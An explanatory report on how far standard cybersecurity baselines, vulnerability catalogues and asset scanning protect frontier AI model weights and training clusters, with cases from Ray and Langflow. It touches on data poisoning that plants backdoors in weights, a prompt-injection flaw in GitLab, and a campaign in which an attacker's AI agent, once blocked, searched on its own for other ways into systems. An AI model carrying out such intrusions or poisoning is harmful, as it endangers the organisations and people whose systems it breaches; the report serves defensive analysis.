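# Whether standard enterprise cybersecurity baselines cover frontier AI model weights and training infrastructure

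## What ordinary baselines require and what a frontier developer must protect

A cybersecurity baseline is a minimum set of security measures that an organisation adopts as standard. Many organisations take theirs from a published list, such as the CIS Controls or the control baselines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both include a routine for finding and fixing known software flaws. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of their time, run a lot of ordinary software, so they need this routine too. They also hold model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The question is how far the standard measures protect the weights and the machines that produce and serve them.

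Standard security measures help considerably but are not enough on their own. Finding and fixing flaws works on the operating systems, libraries and web-facing services around a model much as it does in a bank. It works less well on the specialised hardware of a training cluster (the linked accelerators, hosts, storage and networks on which a developer trains a model). It does almost nothing to protect a weight file, because a thief can copy the file without exploiting any flaw in it. Other baseline measures, such as encryption and access control, do apply to the file, but whether they suffice depends on who is trying to take it. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, holds roughly this view. Its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices calls conventional measures foundational and names the CIS Controls as a source for minimum baselines, but says firms should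 also add practices tailored to frontier AI.

### The loop of listing, matching and fixing

Lists of known flaws, continuous scanning and scheduled patching work as one loop. An organisation lists its machines and the software on them. A scanning tool compares what it finds with public records of known flaws, above all CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the system that gives each known flaw in a product an identifier. Where a product and version match a record, staff install the vendor's fix, or limit the exposure until a fix exists. They then scan again to confirm the fix and catch anything that has changed.

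This loop can fail at any step. Staff may never scan a machine that is missing from the inventory. A component with flaws that nobody has recorded will pass every scan. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the vendor has a fix, so staff have no patch to install.

The CIS Controls put numbers on the loop. CIS (2025), the Center for Internet Security, sets out 18 controls in version 8.1, each divided into specific safeguards. Under Control 1 an enterprise keeps an inventory of every device that can store or process data, reviews it twice a year or more often, and runs a discovery tool at least daily to find devices that nobody registered. Control 2 asks for a similar inventory of software, with title, publisher, installation date and business purpose for each entry. Control 7, "Continuous Vulnerability Management", supplies the rest:

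| Step | Longest interval CIS allows |
|---|---|
| Patch operating systems | One month |
| Patch applications | One month |
| Scan internal machines | Three months |
| Scan machines exposed to the internet | One month |
| Fix the flaws that scans detect | One month, following the enterprise's own risk-based process |

"Continuous" here means that the process never ends, but an internal server can go almost three months between scans and still meet the safeguard.

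CIS also sorts enterprises into three Implementation Groups. IG1 is for small firms with little security expertise. IG3 is for enterprises that employ security specialists and need safeguards against targeted attacks by sophisticated adversaries. A frontier developer plainly belongs in IG3. But all seven safeguards in Control 7 already apply at IG2, so moving up to IG3 adds nothing to a firm's scanning and patching. IG3 does add safeguards in other areas such as data protection, where it calls for an automated tool to identify sensitive data wherever the enterprise stores or sends it, and a log of every access to that data. CIS acknowledges that scanning and patching are not enough, because defenders may always face flaws they cannot fix and need other controls for those.

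NIST describes the same loop in Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of controls. A companion document, SP 800-53B, selects low, moderate and high baselines from that catalogue. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, reproduces the current text of the controls. Three of them matter here.

- **CM-8, system component inventory.** In FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*, this control has the organisation document all components within the system, at whatever level of detail it needs for tracking.
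- **RA-5, vulnerability monitoring and scanning.** As it stands in FedRAMP's *Risk Assessment*, the organisation scans at a frequency that it sets itself, and again when someone reports a new flaw that might affect the system. It then fixes the genuine findings within response times that it also sets itself.
- **SI-2, flaw remediation.** The text in FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity* has the organisation test software and firmware updates for effectiveness and side effects, then install the security-relevant ones within a period of its choosing.

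NIST leaves each organisation to set the intervals that CIS specifies. Federal bodies set some of these deadlines themselves, but an outsider learns little from a private developer's claim to "implement SI-2" unless the developer also discloses the period it uses. An optional extension of RA-5 has the organisation define the breadth and depth of its scanning, so two firms can both satisfy it even if one scans its machines much more deeply than the other.

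On paper, though, these controls apply widely. Under an extension of CM-8, organisations must detect unauthorised hardware, software and firmware (software stored in a hardware device and run beneath the operating system). NIST's guidance, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SI-02 Flaw Remediation*, applies SI-2 to every type of software and firmware. In its guidance on RA-5, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 RA-5*, NIST warns organisations not to overlook switches, routers and networked printers. None of this wording exempts a training cluster. If coverage fails there, the more likely causes are gaps in the flaw catalogues, limits on what scanners can detect, and operators' reluctance to shut systems down for patches.

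### Why "does the baseline cover it?" is two questions

A baseline contains much more than the flaw-fixing loop. SP 800-53 has families of controls for identity, audit logs and physical protection, and the CIS Controls range from account management to penetration testing. So an asset can lie outside the loop and still fall under the baseline.

CIS labels each safeguard with the type of asset it protects. It labels scanning and patching safeguards "Software", and access lists, encryption and the logging of sensitive access "Data". A weight file fits the "Data" label because CIS defines sensitive data as data that must stay private, accurate, reliable and available, and whose unauthorised release or destruction would harm the enterprise or its customers. Scanning and patching hardly apply to the weight file itself, but the data controls do. The Frontier Model Forum explicitly applies several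 of them to weights, recommending strong encryption (such as AES-256) for stored copies, including backups, and encrypted connections whenever the weights move. It also recommends requiring two or more administrators to act together on security-critical tasks.

CIS accepts encryption at the storage layer as the minimum for sensitive data at rest. This protects the data if someone steals a disk, but it does little against someone who has taken over an account or program with permission to read the file, because the storage system decrypts the file for any account or program with that permission. A developer could therefore fully meet the safeguard and still be vulnerable to the kind of theft that matters most here.

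A training cluster contains a lot of firmware. CIS classes firmware as software, so the loop should cover it, but CIS also notes that firmware updates often happen outside the ordinary update process.

### One model, from training data to endpoint

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US policy research organisation RAND, is the fullest public study of what a frontier developer has to protect. It distinguishes five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal deployment, deployment to the public through an interface, and deployment on another organisation's premises.

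Model development starts with training data, much of which has limited value to a thief. Developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, and a rival could do the same. The parts that a developer has written, cleaned or licensed exclusively are worth more. A saboteur has better prospects than a thief at this stage. An outsider who slips chosen examples into the data (an attack known as data poisoning) may be able to teach the model a behaviour that its developer never intended, and checking software version numbers will not reveal the change.

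The data then goes to the training cluster. RAND cites estimates of thousands of GPU-years of computation for GPT-4, and of training costs of $78 million for that model and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are old, but the figures show why developers want to avoid interruptions. During the run, the weights are held in the memory of many accelerators, which communicate over the accelerator fabric, the cluster's high-speed internal network. An intruder on the hosts can look for the weights, the source code and the model's architecture. An even more valuable target is the management plane, the schedulers, firmware tools, network controllers and small supervisory computers that administer the cluster. Some of these can control a server even when its operating system is off. A saboteur who controls the management plane could stop the run or gradually corrupt the computation.

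During training, the cluster regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and training state that let the run resume after a failure. A thief who steals a late checkpoint has most of a finished model and the state needed to continue training it. An attacker who alters a checkpoint also affects everything the developer later trains from it, and one who destroys recent checkpoints forces the run to resume from an earlier point.

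Two sensible recommendations are also in tension when applied to checkpoints. The Frontier Model Forum recommends robust backups so that a developer can recover from corruption or loss. RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems, and warns that thieves can bypass a good defence by stealing a less secure copy. A developer has to follow both recommendations. The usual IT practice of keeping more backups in more places is less clearly right for model weights than for almost any other asset.

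A training run ends with the final weights. RAND concentrates on them because they embody the expensive data, computation and improvements in method that went into the model. Reproducing them means paying for all of that again, but a thief needs only the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND's sources put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

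The size of a frontier model's weights helps the defender. They run to terabytes, so copying them out takes time and visibly increases network traffic. By contrast, the architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize. Most people who use the weights in their work don't need to read the file freely, so a developer can also protect it with a restrictive interface.

Copies of the weights then spread as researchers fine-tune the model, staff use it internally, and customers reach it through an inference endpoint, a network service that runs the trained model and answers requests. A commercial endpoint has to be online nearly all the time, so the developer can't use the simplest protection, which is to disconnect it. A thief who breaks into the servers behind it finds weights loaded and ready to run. A thief who can't break in may still be able to query the model enough to train an imitation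 of it, which RAND includes in its definition of the risk. A saboteur could take the service offline or tamper with what customers receive from it. Where another organisation runs the model on its own premises, the developer also depends on that organisation's baseline.

### Theft, tampering and disruption

Security practitioners classify the harms in this sequence as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Theft is a loss of confidentiality, and the owner may not notice it because the thief copies the asset and leaves the original in place. Tampering changes the asset, which is a loss of integrity, and disruption makes it unusable, which is a loss of availability. CIS observes that availability sometimes matters more to an enterprise than confidentiality, which is reasonable for ordinary business data. After a ransomware attack, a good backup lets the firm resume work.

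CIS adds that backups do not help with data that attackers have already stolen, which is the central problem for weights. A developer can restore a damaged checkpoint or restart a stalled cluster at some expense, but nobody can recall a stolen copy. A developer can also undo tampering, but only after noticing it.

All of this concerns closed weights, which a developer intends to keep private. RAND points out that once a developer has released a model to the public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value.

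### Attacker classes and Security Levels

Whether a defence is good enough depends on the attacker, so RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the attackers' resources and skill. Each class includes the abilities of those below it. Each also has a corresponding Security Level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system able to withstand attacks of that class.

| Level and attacker class | What the system can likely stop | Typical attackers |
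|---|---|---|
| SL1 against OC1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 against OC2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts, of moderate effort or without a specific target | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority work |
| SL3 against OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
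| SL4 against OC4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the foremost of which can mount over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 against OC5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

RAND's description of SL5 is weaker than the table can show. It refers to a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations, and in 2024 RAND judged the level unachievable with the means then available. The scale also covers only theft. RAND acknowledges that integrity and availability matter but leaves them out of scope, so reaching SL4 would not show that a developer's training data was clean or its cluster hard to disable.

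For each security level (SL), RAND lists the minimum measures a system would need, including all those from the levels below. It asks for "moderately frequent" software updates at SL1, "frequent" ones at SL2 and "very frequent" ones at SL3. At SL4, RAND stops raising the update frequency and instead calls for reducing the amount of software an attacker can reach and building critical protections into hardware. Compliance with FedRAMP's High baseline, which is demanding by commercial standards, is one of several dozen measures at SL4.

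These lists are expert judgement, based on the literature and on RAND's interviews with 32 specialists from government, the security industry and the AI companies. RAND offers them as a guide for calibration and does not claim that they are a complete standard. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

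## What vulnerability catalogues record about AI software, hardware and models

Scanning and patching depend on vulnerability records that other organisations write. After someone discovers a flaw, a numbering authority, an organisation authorised by the CVE Program, can give it a CVE identifier and publish a record. Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, may then add a severity score, the type of weakness and a machine-readable list of affected products to the record. If attackers exploit the flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA may add it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue and give federal agencies a deadline for fixing it.

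Flaws in publicly released AI software go through the first two steps much as other flaws do. Enrichment has been selective for all software since April 2026, and AI libraries are less likely to qualify for it than operating systems. Model weights and a developer's private software hardly enter the system, because it exists to help people fix products in public use.

### Discovery has outrun the records

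AI models have made flaws much easier to find. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lets organisations that secure critical software use its most capable models for cyber work. These organisations found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to company figures that the broadcaster CNA reported in *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. CVE numbering authorities published about 67,000 vulnerability records of all kinds between January and 18 September, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026).

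These figures don't measure the same thing. Anthropic surveyed a limited number of partners, and expects the true total to be at least five times higher. Two partners may have found the same flaw, and some of the flaws are probably in private code that will never get a public record. But there is also a delay between finding a flaw and recording it. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ben Edwards of the data company Empirical Security said that people still have to review, validate and coordinate each finding before it becomes a record. Participants said that incoming reports had increased tenfold or more, and that many were duplicates or false positives.

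The delay matters for AI infrastructure because so much of it uses open-source software. Speakers at the forum said that maintainers with little money or staff now face far more vulnerability reports. They also said that AI tools are finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it is unclear who should assign an identifier. Until someone publishes a record of a flaw, scanners miss it, even though an attacker with tools like the discoverer's may know about it.

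The CVE Program has responded with a six-month trial that lets leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they discover, on terms set out in its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. OpenAI and Anthropic have received temporary status under the trial, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*. Participants must supply reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. They may not assign an identifier if the product's supplier is a numbering authority. For other suppliers' products, they can publish after 72 hours if no other authority has acted, and they should propose a fix where feasible.

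The pilot treats AI companies as finders of flaws. It may speed up vulnerability records for open-source software that AI developers depend on, but it gives them no new duty to publish flaws in their own private systems.

### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026. They define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". A numbering authority should assign an identifier if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product falls within the authority's agreed scope.

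The authority with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, gets the first chance to decide whether to catalogue a flaw. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide. A supplier therefore can't keep a public flaw out of the catalogue just by ignoring it.

Nor can an authority turn a flaw away simply because it involves AI. The rules forbid treating the type of technology as the sole basis for a decision, and they mention machine learning by name. A flaw in a public training framework, a GPU driver or a cluster scheduler is as eligible as one in a word processor. Other rules do exclude much of what a frontier developer has to worry about:

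- **Private products.** Authorities should not assign identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. This excludes in-house training code and unreleased weights. If a developer modifies a public scheduler for its own use, the flaws it inherits may have records, but the ones its engineers add will not.
- **Local mistakes.** Insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities. Well-understood changes that an authorised user makes should not. If an engineer opens a store of checkpoints to the internet, no CVE record follows.
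- **Physical theft.** Theft is not a vulnerability in itself, and authorities should not treat physical access to a processor or memory as one either.

The rule on physical attacks has an exception that matters for AI hardware. If a product has a specific feature or a supported claim of defence against a physical attack, a way around that defence counts as a vulnerability. The rules give the example of a product that boots only with known good components. The same reasoning should apply to confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted in memory and shield it from the host system, wherever the vendor claims that it resists physical attack. Ordinary flaws in accelerators and their firmware are eligible without a claim of this kind, and hardware suppliers can act as numbering authorities for their own products.

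Suppliers set their own rules on whether flaws in hosted services get CVE identifiers. Under its CVE assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its own servers. It also excludes misconfigurations, and handles jailbreaks and other model behaviour through separate channels. Leaving out server flaws is reasonable from the customers' standpoint, because they can't patch OpenAI's servers, but it means outsiders can learn very little about the security of an inference endpoint by counting CVE records against its operator.

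### Whether a model can have a CVE

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the most developed case for leaving models out of the catalogue. It sorts proposals for model CVEs into three groups. Some describe bugs in the software that loads or serves a model. Some describe supply-chain problems such as tampered weights, which NVIDIA would rather track with supply-chain controls. The rest describe statistical tendencies that models share, such as memorising training data or being susceptible to adversarial prompts.

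NVIDIA compares an attack on a model to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends crafted queries through an application that fails to sanitize them and extracts secrets from a database one bit at a time. The database works as designed, so a CVE should name the application, which contains the flaw. On this view, a model that answers a hostile prompt is also working as designed, and the fault lies with whoever exposed it without adequate controls.

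Two questions then decide whether a model deserves its own identifier:

1. Has the model failed at its intended inference function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem particular to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it, or does it restate a class of attack that works on all models?

NVIDIA answers no to both in almost every case. The one exception is deliberate poisoning of training data that plants a reproducible backdoor in particular weights. Users could track those weights as a distinct object, so a CVE "may" be warranted, although NVIDIA thinks checks on where data and weights came from will often work better.

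The second question, whether a record would help anyone fix anything, seems much more useful than the first because it is easier to settle. "Intended function" is open to interpretation. For example, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests could reasonably say that the model failed when it complied.

The CVE Program's view is close to NVIDIA's. Its AI working group has drafted a playbook on when problems in AI products should get identifiers, and told the CVE Board (2025) that most of these problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. One example is CVE-2024-3303, a record reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. It describes a prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue. The record lists GitLab and the affected versions, so an administrator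 can check the installed version and upgrade.

Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, argue that CVE and the NVD suit static flaws in code but miss flaws that come from training data or model behaviour. They propose a separate database with its own AI-CVE identifiers, a catalogue of AI weaknesses, and a bill of materials that records a model's data, architecture and dependencies. They also want severity scores to be reassessed as a model changes.

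In *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post for the security vendor Zafran, Keller blames inconsistent reporting and uneven fixes on the lack of a common standard. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also calls for new AI standards, but proposes building them into established frameworks such as the CVE Program. Both firms sell security products and would benefit from more attention to the gap.

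Fazelnia and colleagues give a worked example, membership inference, that partly supports NVIDIA's position. In this attack, an attacker trains imitation models to learn from a target model's answers whether a particular record was in the target's training data. They rate the flaw 9.0 out of 10 and offer three remedies. Two change only what the service returns, by reporting just the most probable classes or rounding the probabilities, so an operator can apply them without changing the model. The third adds controlled noise to the data or parameters during training, which no application upgrade can do.

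Critics of the established vulnerability system have a stronger case on vocabulary and scoring. Existing severity scores barely measure gradual damage to the quality of a model's decisions. But the system has begun to adapt. The GitLab record, for example, uses CWE-1427, a weakness type written specifically for language-model prompts.

Four cases make the disagreement more concrete:

| Case | CVE rules and NVIDIA's test | What an AI-specific identifier would add | What staff could do with a record |
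|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in a public model server | Eligible; the record names the server | Very little | Match the version and patch it |
| Loader that runs code hidden in a weight file | Eligible; the record names the loader or framework | Perhaps a list of affected models | Update the loader or switch to a safer file format |
| Public weight file with a planted backdoor | Possible but optional | A definite place for that version of the model | Find the copies and stop using them |
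| Stolen private weight file | Not eligible | Nothing, as the file has no defect | Nothing |

NVIDIA accepts that the server bug and the unsafe loader should both have CVEs, and a separate AI database would mostly duplicate those entries.

The real disagreement is over the poisoned file. Under the CVE rules, authorities "may" treat a product modified to become malicious as a vulnerability, so two authorities could reach opposite decisions about the same file. There are precedents in ordinary software, such as CVE-2026-33634, which the security firm Expel lists as "Embedded Malicious Code" affecting particular versions of the security scanner Trivy. A backdoored public model could also get a CVE identifier, which would help people who had downloaded it.

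It would not help with a frontier developer's own closed model, because the rule on private products excludes such models. The developer would have to find the backdoor itself and keep its own record of which checkpoints were affected.

Neither scheme covers a stolen weight file. If the thief got in through a flaw in a public product, that flaw can have a CVE, but if the thief used an employee's password, there may be nothing to record. NVIDIA also discusses attackers who extract weights or imitate a model through its query interface, and attributes this to unrestricted queries or overly detailed outputs. A service operator can correct those settings, but settings on a private server are unlikely to produce a public record.

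### How much of the catalogue concerns AI

The largest count of AI-related vulnerabilities is in Maugeri's *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (2025). He built a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into three categories: unrelated to AI, AI supply chain, and adversarial AI. In its actor-critic design, one part of the system proposed a classification and another criticised it. The system then mapped the adversarial cases onto NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

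About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain made up about 1.05% of all records (about 1,340), and adversarial attacks made up only 0.52% (about 670). Disclosures related to adversarial attacks increased only from 2024, and some categories in NIST's taxonomy had few examples.

A frontier developer also has to patch Linux, network switches and web services, and most flaws in those count as unrelated to AI, so 1.57% is not the share of the developer's flaws that the catalogue covers. The small adversarial share is also hard to interpret. Few such flaws may exist in the products that CVE covers, or researchers may rarely report them and authorities may be reluctant to accept them. Maugeri recommends fuller write-ups and sources beyond the public CVE list.

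The catalogue has also grown a great deal since he counted. Authorities issued 48,171 CVEs in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported that one of the higher forecasts for the year, as of April 2026, was 70,135. By September, the projection SC Media cited had risen to about 96,000, about double the 2025 total.

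Disclosures of serious flaws have increased too. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June 2026. That was about 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, the model family behind Glasswing.

### Selective enrichment and silent scanners

NIST used to aim to enrich every CVE. It stopped on 15 April 2026. As NIST (2026) explained, submissions had grown 263% between 2020 and 2025, and those in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the database now concentrates on three groups:

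- flaws in the KEV catalogue, which it aims to enrich within one business day of their listing;
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses;
- flaws in "critical software" as Executive Order 14028 defines it, which includes software that runs with elevated privileges, has direct access to networking or computing resources, or controls access to data.

Other new CVEs still appear in the database, but NIST marks them as lowest priority and does not schedule them for enrichment. It also moved all unenriched records with an NVD publication date before 1 March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category. According to an inspector general's report cited in the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), this backlog grew from about 13,000 to over 27,000 entries and was projected to reach 60,000 in 2026. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record, and NIST will do so as resources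 allow.

NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. This is probably a small loss, since *Policy Pulse* reports that NIST's scores matched those of independent assessors only 12% of the time.

The lower layers of a training cluster fit these criteria fairly well. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists operating systems, hypervisors and container environments among the critical categories. There is also a good case for including GPU drivers, which run with high privileges, and cluster schedulers, which control computing resources. The case is weaker for a Python library that reads datasets or assembles a model, because it usually runs with the permissions of whoever started it, though it may still qualify if a federal agency uses it. The criteria alone don't establish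 whether the NVD will enrich records for a particular library, so a developer has to check the status of each relevant record.

The part of enrichment that matters most to a scanner is CPE (Common Platform Enumeration), a standard format for product names that lets machines match them. NIST adds a CPE statement to a record to specify which products and versions the flaw affects. A scanner that relies on CPE can therefore miss an outdated AI library if NIST has not scheduled the flaw's record for enrichment. The scanner finds the library on the host, converts its name to CPE form, finds no match in the NVD and reports no problem. It does so even if the numbering authority has already published the library's name and the fixed version, because they are in a field that the scanner doesn't use.

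Many scanners can find the flaw in other ways. Three large commercial suppliers, Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7, publish their own identifiers for the flaws their products detect. Expel checked how well these three covered the flaws with the most evidence of exploitation in ten popular AI tools. Coverage was 100% for Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, and for Ollama, which runs models on a local computer, but 22% for software from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

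These figures come from a vendor and rest on a very small sample. For most tools, Expel checked three flaws against three suppliers, so 22% means two of nine checks. It gives two different figures for the gateway LiteLLM. True coverage may well be better, because Expel counted only one family of Tenable's checks, though it acknowledges that other Tenable modules cover AI flaws, and Qualys rarely makes its identifiers public. The figures do suggest that a developer should test its scanner against the AI packages it uses.

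Some public sources do not use CPE. Suppliers that are numbering authorities must publish their vulnerability information without requiring a login, so a cluster operator can follow its driver and firmware vendors' notices directly. GitHub publishes advisories for open-source projects, and Expel's tables link to them for flaws in Langflow and several other tools. OSV, an open database that Google started, lists flaws under the package names and version numbers that developers use to install software.

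Package names work better than CPE for matching Python libraries. At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat recommended including package URLs, which identify a component by its source, in an organisation's software inventory and searching on those. These methods don't help much with a private fork whose name and version no longer match anything public.

CISA and NIST both want to repair the system, but neither has a quick remedy. CISA has published a framework for better CVE records, but one consultant told IT Pro that it contains potential measures without deadlines (*CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, 2026). In August, NIST asked for ideas on modernising the NVD. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded by proposing four structural changes in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*.

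### Exploited flaws in Ray and Langflow

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python and machine-learning work across many machines, so it is close to the centre of an AI developer's operations. Two of its flaws have had very different histories.

CVE-2023-48022 concerns Ray's job submission interface, which by default runs jobs without checking who sent them. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputes that this is a vulnerability because it tells users to run Ray only inside a trusted network. Under the CVE rules, the authorities that assign CVE identifiers should treat a default setting that allows direct exploitation as a vulnerability, but they may decide otherwise if the default is consistently well documented and widely known. When a dispute stays open, the record carries a "disputed" tag with an explanation.

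Scan-and-patch routines handle disputed vulnerability records badly. A supplier that considers the behaviour intentional has little reason to issue a patch. Whether a cluster is at risk depends on who can reach it over the network, which can't be determined from a version number. Staff who filter out disputed records may never see the warning. The CVE Board discussed permanently disputed records in October 2025. Some members suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final ruling, while others preferred to show users both positions and let them judge.

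Under the terms of the pilot for AI companies, participants should not assign an identifier if the supplier does not support the exposed installation. On a strict reading, this rule would support Anyscale's position, and CVE-2023-48022 would never have had a record.

CVE-2025-62593 is a more conventional flaw, which SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* describes as a weak check on requests from web browsers. Ray tried to block these requests by looking for "Mozilla" at the start of the text a browser sends to identify itself, but attackers could bypass the check through Firefox and Safari. They could combine this with DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat a private local service as part of the attacker's website. A developer who opened a malicious page, or one with a compromised advertisement, could end up running the attacker's code.

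The flaw became public in November 2025 with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, and Ray 2.52.0 fixes it. CISA added it to the KEV catalogue in August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to act. A developer that updated Ray every month would probably have removed the flaw long before then. But its inventory would have needed to include researchers' own machines, which were the main targets and may have access to code and weights that an outsider can't reach.

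Attackers moved faster against Langflow. CISA listed one of its flaws, CVE-2026-33017, on 25 March 2026, according to Expel. A second, CVE-2026-9198, lets anyone run code on a default installation without logging in. Langflow's developers fixed it in July, and CISA listed it on 5 August with a deadline of 7 August, according to The Hacker News (2026). An organisation that took the full month CIS allows for application patches could still have been vulnerable when the attacks began.

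KEV entries for AI software remain rare. Expel tracks more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs across 50 vendors and finds evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them, or about 50. This is again a vendor's count, and it accepts published demonstrations and scores that predict exploitation as evidence, as well as observed attacks. Most of the ten tools that Expel examines in detail help people build applications and agents, so the count is more informative about companies that use AI than about the clusters where a frontier developer trains its models.

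A KEV listing also comes late, because CISA waits for evidence of exploitation before adding a flaw. If NIST has left an AI library's flaw unscheduled for enrichment, a listing will prompt NIST to add the missing CPE data within about a day, but attackers are already using the flaw by then. If a state intelligence service uses an unknown flaw against a single AI developer, CISA may never have anything to list.

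A single catalogued vulnerability may matter little to an attacker who can look for others. The Hacker News describes a recent campaign in which an attacker used an AI agent, running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to look for ways into internet-facing systems. The agent first tried to exploit CVE-2026-33017 in a Langflow installation, but the target's restrictive configuration blocked it. It then researched other flaws on its own, including some in the automation tool n8n, to find another way in.

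## What asset scanning sees in a training cluster

A vulnerability record helps a developer only if the developer knows it runs the affected product. Scanning identifies the products in use, but no single method covers every layer of a training cluster, and none reveals much about traffic between accelerators.

### Four ways of looking

The simplest method is a network probe. A scanner on another machine sends packets to a range of addresses and records which ones answer, which ports are open and how each service identifies itself. CISA's *BOD 23-01*, a 2022 directive to US federal civilian agencies, calls this step asset discovery and says it usually needs no special access. A probe returns a list of devices and a rough guess at their software. According to CISA's guidance on the directive (2022), trying every address is feasible only on smaller networks that use IPv4, the older internet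 addressing scheme. On other networks, an operator can watch passing traffic for machines it doesn't recognise.

A scanner can also log in to a host with a privileged account, read the installed packages, kernel version and configuration, and compare exact versions with records of known vulnerabilities. An agent, a program that stays on the host, collects the same information without waiting for a scheduled login. Many agents also record running processes and network connections. CISA accepts either method and says that full visibility of applications and configurations typically requires privileged access.

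In the fourth method, a tool reads a container image (an application packaged with its libraries) or a project's package list and reports the names and versions of the software inside. Staff can do this before anything runs, but the job that runs later may differ from what was scanned.

CISA warns that attackers commonly target the accounts that perform privileged scanning. On a training cluster, an account that can read every file on every node can probably read checkpoints too. A developer should therefore restrict a scanning account to the commands it needs and protect it about as carefully as the weights.

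### One accelerator node, from the top down

An accelerator node is a server that holds several accelerators. A data-processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors. The table runs from the software researchers use to the switch that connects the node to others.

| Layer | What finds it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Python packages | Image or package-list inspection; an agent that searches the file system | Network probes; login scans that read only the operating system's package list |
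| Container image | Inspection where the developer stores its images | Periodic host scans, if the container starts and stops between them |
| Host operating system | Login or agent | Image inspection; network probes can only guess the version |
| Accelerator driver | Login or agent with a check for that driver | Network probes and image inspection |
| Accelerator firmware | The vendor's tool on the host, or a query to the BMC | Network probes, image inspection and many general host scans |
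| Network card or DPU | The vendor's tool for a plain card; a separate login or agent for a DPU | An ordinary agent on the host |
| BMC | A probe, login or query on the management network | Scanners on other networks, most host agents and image inspection |
| Switch | A probe, login or query on the management network | Host agents and image inspection |

Python packages are hard to track because researchers install them in many places, including home directories and shared storage. Many packages also bundle compiled libraries that don't appear in the package list. Even when a scanner finds a package, missing CPE data may prevent it from matching the package to a known vulnerability.

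CISA's directive excludes containers because they are ephemeral. A short job can start and finish between two scans, so the scans can miss its container. Inspecting the stored images solves this if the cluster can run only those images. It works less well if jobs download more packages as they start, which is common in research.

The accelerator driver's core runs in the host's kernel, but programs in the container need matching libraries, which container software commonly copies or links in from the host when the job starts. Image inspection therefore doesn't find these libraries. A login scan can also miss the driver if staff installed it with the vendor's own installer and the scanner checks only the operating system's package list.

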